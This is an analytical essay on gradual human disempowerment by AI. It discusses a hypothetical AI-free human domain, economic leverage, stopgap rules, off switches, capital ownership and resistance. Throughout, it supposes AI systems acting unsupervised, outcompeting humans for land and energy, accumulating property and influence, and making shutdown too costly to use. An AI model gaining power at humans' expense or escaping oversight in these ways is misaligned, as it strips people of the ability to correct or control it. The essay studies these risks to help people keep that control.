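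A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them earn it by doing useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for more than a century roughly 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work, the customers will earn and spend much less, and the café's landlord may make more money by letting the building to a data centre.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says in an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud also repeats the explanation that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets, which needed large numbers of trained men, were beating armies of knights and poorly armed peasants.

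Cultures have so far needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers usually faded with them, which limited the harm it could do. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex, although a crusade also helped destroy them. If AI systems can pass ideas to one another, a belief could keep spreading even if it were disastrous for humans.

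A remedy in one system can weaken people in another. Suppose wages disappear and the government replaces them with a universal payment. Citizens would still have an income, but it would come from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. This would give the state leverage over everyone who receives the payment.

The second step is the hardest to test, because nobody has seen a society that didn't need its people. Retired people in rich democracies mostly live well on what others produce, but they vote, and nearly every worker expects to retire. thezvi doubts that paying taxes gives people much influence over governments, and thinks governments listen mainly because people can rebel or refuse to work. Robot soldiers and AI workers would weaken both threats.

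### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have less say in its direction. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because suppliers stop making what people need.

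The paper uses Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread their knowledge, and ties between their nations have grown stronger. Yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. A reserved human domain could likewise have better music and livelier festivals than today but no influence outside the domain.

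The comparison illustrates the outcome well but is weak evidence for the mechanism. Native nations became marginal partly because governments removed them by force and broke up their land by law, not only because their neighbours grew faster and gradually stopped needing them.

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people's work, offer a closer test. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Duvenaud describes Saudi Arabia, where many of the royal family's relatives have comfortable make-work jobs that they would lose if they caused trouble. Norway also grew rich on oil, but its government has shared the wealth and remained democratic.

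Political scientists still disagree about how much oil harms democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights before the windfall arrives. But most Norwegians still had jobs, paid taxes and could go on strike after the discovery, so Norway doesn't show how a democracy would fare if it no longer needed its people's work.

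### A domain that nobody needs

Applied to a reserved human domain, the argument becomes simpler:

1. The domain depends on outsiders for supplies, defence or the law that protects it.
2. Outsiders don't depend on the domain for anything important.
3. When only one side can do without the other, that side sets the terms.
4. So outsiders set the domain's terms, even if no AI ever crosses the boundary.

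Suppose a town of ten thousand people has an elected council and no AI inside its limits. A fund that taxes automated firms pays each resident $40,000 a year. The town's own farms and workshops produce another $10,000 per person, and food, heat and medicine cost $15,000 per person. Without the payments, each resident would be $5,000 a year short of what they need to live, whereas outsiders could buy their cheese from someone else if the town stopped trading.

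In the third year, the fund's managers ask the town to limit newcomers, since each one costs them $40,000. Three years later, they ask it to limit births for the same reason. They then ask for a ban on protests at the depot where deliveries arrive, and finally for a school course on why the payments are fair. Suppose residents dislike these four conditions as much as losing $1,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $3,000 a year, respectively. Each time, the council debates freely and votes yes, because refusing would cost $40,000.

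Outsiders now decide who may live in the town, how many children residents may have and what those children learn. The council controls these matters only in name, although no machine has entered the town and nobody has overruled the council. The four conditions together cost residents the equivalent of $10,000, so the managers could ask for much more.

Coal miners in a company town could at least strike when the owners demanded too much, but people who live on payments can't, because they have no jobs. Duvenaud illustrates the leverage they lack with the Canadian truckers who, in early 2022, protested against a vaccine requirement by driving to Ottawa and blocking its streets for weeks. In an automated economy, Duvenaud says, nobody would have big trucks to block a street with. The truckers' leverage was limited, however, since the government used emergency powers to clear the protest and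 kept the requirement for months afterwards.

Poverty is probably not the main danger for the town. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would need to double 16 times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000, which wouldn't take long if it doubled every few months. A rich outside economy could therefore pay the town generously for very little, but the residents would still have to accept its conditions.

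The payments could also turn residents against other recipients. When people earn a living by producing things, one person's success rarely makes another poorer. If thousands of towns share one fund, each can gain by persuading the managers that its way of life deserves more than the next town's. Duvenaud expects many people without jobs to become more or less full-time activists, and governments to restrict protest because they can't function under constant agitation. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubts that this pressure would be strong enough to defeat people who still had wealth and wanted to keep their rights.

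The third premise is too strong as it stands. Parents don't set harsh terms for babies, and Finland can't dictate to Åland, although Åland has far fewer people and no army. Affection restrains parents, while Finland is restrained by its constitution, its neighbour Sweden and concern for its reputation. The town would be safer if the law fixed its payment and no manager could attach conditions. But someone outside the town would have to uphold that law, so the residents would still rely on people or machines that didn't need them.

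People who lose leverage may also be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions to machines isn't enough to meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the machines or revise the arrangement. By this standard, the town could recover if its residents still voted in national elections and those elections still decided who ran the fund.

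### When the neighbours see waste

Outsiders might also come to believe that keeping a human domain is wrong. Duvenaud imagines a family, or a commune of up to a hundred people, living in luxury on an acre of land long after the machine economy has filled most of the planet. The same land and energy could run perhaps millions of virtual beings, who might be more sympathetic and seem morally superior. Other people and machines could then see these "legacy" humans as "criminally decadent".

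A milder version of this already happens with housing. People defend property taxes by arguing that they encourage older owners to leave large houses that young families could put to better use. The tax makes the owners pay for keeping those houses, and people can support it without any hostility toward the owners.

Wiblin objects that by then humans would surely have made a deal to keep part of the Earth, and that machines could find far more land and energy in space. Duvenaud asks who would be on the other side of the deal, and compares humans to monkeys living beside a growing city. If one government runs the city and likes monkeys, it may protect a forest for them, but if the city grows one household at a time, whoever lives next to the last trees has a good reason to cut them down.

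People might also side with the machines. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users had become attached to it that the company brought it back. Duvenaud expects some people with poor prospects to campaign for AI rights, and thinks defenders of human interests may look like reactionaries. Keeping AI out of a reserved domain does not stop opinion from changing in the rest of society, where voters or machines decide whether to keep protecting the domain.

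This prediction depends on how moral opinion will change over decades, which nobody can forecast well. Societies also keep many things that could be put to more profitable use. New York has left the 843 acres of Central Park unbuilt, although apartments there would be very valuable. But New Yorkers use the park and vote on what happens to it, while a human domain that outsiders never visited would have fewer people willing to defend it.

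### Limits on AI as stopgaps

*Gradual Disempowerment* considers rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in specific domains and restrict its ownership of property. It predicts that such rules will "serve mostly as stopgaps", because they usually sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by getting around them.

Like a fixed penalty for crossing a boundary, a rule that deters evasion today may stop doing so as AI improves. If a law let only humans approve business loans, banks might obey it until it became cheaper to hire clerks to sign whatever an AI recommended.

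The paper adds that limits work badly unless most countries adopt them. If only some do, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. thezvi thinks limiting the use of AI would be even harder than stopping its development, because many humans would agree to act as "sock puppets" who own property or make decisions on an AI's behalf. A human overseer who challenged the AI's decisions would slow everything down and might lose the job.

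Like the argument from competition, this reasoning is strong for bottlenecks such as docks and much weaker for criminal sentencing, where keeping humans gives up little. So if the stopgap claim is right, small and symbolic reservations will probably last longest, and those that protect people's leverage will face the most pressure.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that keep chasing visible crises and hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. Without safeguards, people's capacity to govern in the simulation falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Combining ways to contest AI decisions with guaranteed attention for important problems delays this to 25–35 years but doesn't prevent it. These results follow from assumed equations, so they show how such a decline could work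 but provide little evidence about when one would happen.

Sahoo would reserve some important choices for human deliberation, even though humans are not better at making them, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. Other proposals include constitutionally protected budgets for long-term problems, and limits on corporate political speech to keep corporations from turning economic power into political power. All of these are deliberately inefficient, which makes them prone to the same evasion as the loan law.

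A stopgap could still be very useful. Duvenaud points out that people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and expects coordination to improve while human influence declines. If a reservation kept people influential for another ten years, they might still have a say when countries became able to make lasting agreements.

### Keeping control of force and law

One reply is to reserve the few powers that control everything else. Humans would command the police and the army, make the laws and keep the power to shut down AI systems. They could then let AI run the farms, banks and hospitals, because they could always take back control.

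This reply does the most to restore leverage. But it puts humans in charge of the outside economy, so it is no longer a proposal for a domain separate from it, and the residents of one island couldn't adopt it alone.

A ruler can also lose power while keeping the title, and Duvenaud uses the British monarchy as an example. Monarchs still have to approve every law, but none has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. Debate and decision-making moved to Parliament and the press, and the monarch gradually stopped mattering. A human president who signs what AI advisers draft could lose power in the same way without ever losing a vote.

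An off switch is less useful if AI runs the power grid, the hospitals and the food supply, because switching it off could hurt people more than the abuse they wanted to stop. Everyone would know this, so the threat of a shutdown would deter only abuses worse than a long blackout. Humans would have more usable power if they could switch off one service at a time and kept enough skills and supplies to manage without it for a month.

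Reserving force for humans would at least make a coup harder. Today a coup leader has to persuade soldiers to go along. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access could be enough. Keeping humans in every military job would put a country at a disadvantage against rival states, but domestic policing doesn't face the same competitive pressure. A country could automate its air defences and still let only humans arrest its citizens or break up a protest. Those police officers could refuse an order, and their families would live among the people they policed.

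### Owning part of the outside economy

Residents who owned shares in the automated firms would receive dividends by right, without having to please a fund's managers. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, describes a future where humans live well as rentiers, contributing almost nothing but collecting most of the value because they own the capital. Millidge thinks this may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but doesn't expect it to happen by default, even if humans own all the capital at the start.

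The historical comparison is with Britain's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they captured little of the new wealth and others overtook them. Duvenaud makes the same comparison, and also blames institutions that leave ordinary investors out. At the time of the interview, most of the big AI companies were private, so an average person who expected AI to boom could not invest in them directly.

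The aristocrats' decline was slow and incomplete. The House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, and the Grosvenor family is still extremely rich because it owns much of central London. Owners who kept the right assets did well for centuries, though people much like them ran the legal system.

Whether the domain's share would shrink depends partly on investment returns. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, because they could hire better managers and reach more opportunities. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that instead assumes everyone will earn the same return because they have equally good AI advisers, so their shares of the total never change.

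Even with equal returns, residents who live on their holdings will fall behind owners who don't. Suppose a domain starts out owning 1% of the capital in the outside economy, that capital grows by 30% a year, and all the other owners reinvest everything.

| The domain's fund | Share after 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 30%, residents spend nothing | 1% | 1% |
| Earns 30%, residents spend 3% of it a year | 0.40% | 0.05% |
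| Earns 28%, residents spend nothing | 0.63% | 0.21% |
| Earns 28%, residents spend 3% of it a year | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Residents would be extremely rich in every row, so ownership protects them well against poverty. It protects their influence less well, because their shareholder votes would count for less each year.

Ownership also works only while somebody enforces it. thezvi expects many owners to let their AIs pursue a goal unsupervised, because supervised AIs would lose to unsupervised ones. The owners would then have legal title to AIs that nobody was directing. Duvenaud doubts that very productive and persuasive machines would remain without property rights forever. Once they could own things, they might earn higher returns than any human.

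### Loyal delegates and self-sufficiency

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests AI delegates that would represent people faithfully and keep up with the AI systems they deal with. A reserved domain could keep such delegates outside its boundary to represent it. They could read the fund's thousand-page contracts, warn the council that accepting the third condition would make the fourth impossible to refuse, and find other towns with the same complaint.

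Duvenaud calls AI that is loyal to its users the biggest reason for hope, but sees two problems. People may all get excellent advice and still fail to coordinate, as governments did before the First World War. A government might also deny citizens AI that helps them organise against it. It could keep fully obedient systems for itself and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

The town would have trouble checking its delegates, because its residents use no advanced AI and couldn't follow the negotiations. It could hire several delegates from different makers and ask each to criticise the others' deals. A bigger difficulty is that even brilliant delegates could do little for a town with nothing to offer. Delegates would be most valuable early on, while people still had work, votes and property to bargain with.

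Of these replies, only self-sufficiency directly challenges the first premise. The town doesn't have to replace the whole $40,000. If it raised its own production from $10,000 to $15,000 per person, losing the payments would leave residents poor but alive, so they could refuse a condition they hated. This would require more people to grow food and fewer to run theatres, even in years when the payments arrived on time and the extra farms looked pointless.

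The town would still depend on outsiders for defence, clean air and the law that protects its land. Self-sufficiency would therefore protect residents from the fund's managers but not from a neighbour who wants the valley.

### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In these stories, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and people hardly react. In real societies, such losses also provoke resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did.

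Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates markets heavily and has strong social insurance, China's Communist Party controls how firms use AI, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary standards. A loss of human influence might go far in one of these places and stall in another. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that fear of the technology could change events before it arrives.

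This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but the examples of resistance include a failure as well as a success. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, made breaking the frames punishable by death and kept the machines. The writers won because studios still needed them. If resistance works because human work is needed, people have to resist before that need disappears. Jedlička accepts that some futures may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever is already in power.

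A reserved human domain might result from such a conflict. Frightened voters could demand one while their votes still mattered, much as blind masseurs in South Korea won back their reservation by protesting. Its terms would depend on how much leverage people had when they won it.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by thezvi, asks when humans were ever in control, and expects rival AIs to check one another rather than unite against people. thezvi replies that nobody needed to be in charge while every powerful institution depended on human cooperation, and that the argument never assumed the AIs would unite. Checks and balances among humans, for example, have not protected monkeys. Cowen's objection is a good answer to the fear that AIs will conspire, but it mostly doesn't address the argument about institutions' dependence on people.

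### Whether losing influence is bad

A commenter on the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agrees that humans will probably lose power but thinks a peaceful loss need not be bad. People accept that their children will inherit the world, the commenter argues, and could see sophisticated AIs the same way. Many individual British aristocrats gained from industry, became industrialists themselves and came to care about people outside their class. Humans could likewise enjoy what AI produces, and some could join the AIs by uploading their minds.

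Duvenaud estimates a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, but would lower this to 5% to 10% if he decided that whatever flourishes under competition is good. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which future should count as a success.

Duvenaud responds to people who don't mind being replaced by asking when it would happen. Someone may feel calm about other beings running the Earth in a thousand years, but their children will probably have children of their own, and on some particular day somebody would have to starve, replace or upload one of that person's descendants. Duvenaud also thinks competition selects for growth and not for kindness or beauty, so a future that nobody steered would be good only by luck. If people keep control, they can still decide later that AIs should inherit everything.

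Keeping humans in control has moral risks too. Wiblin suggests that if AIs can have experiences, people might exploit them indefinitely, and someone who expected that could reasonably prefer AIs to gain some power. Duvenaud replies that competing machines might mistreat machines of their own. A reserved human domain avoids part of this problem because its residents don't use advanced AI for their work. They avoid less of it if they live on payments from an economy that uses advanced AI.

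People can also live well with little influence over the world. Most people today can't change their country's foreign policy, and the Amish make little attempt to. Residents of a human domain might be content to run their own schools and farms while AI decided what to do with the rest of the galaxy. For them, disempowerment would mean losing the ability to refuse demands about those schools and farms.

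The comparison with aristocrats may also be too reassuring. Aristocrats who lost their privileges were still citizens of a country that needed people and gave them all rights. Horses lost their place in the same industrial economy. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because farmers bought tractors and stopped breeding the animals. Many of the remaining horses had easier lives than their ancestors, but their owners decided how many there would be.
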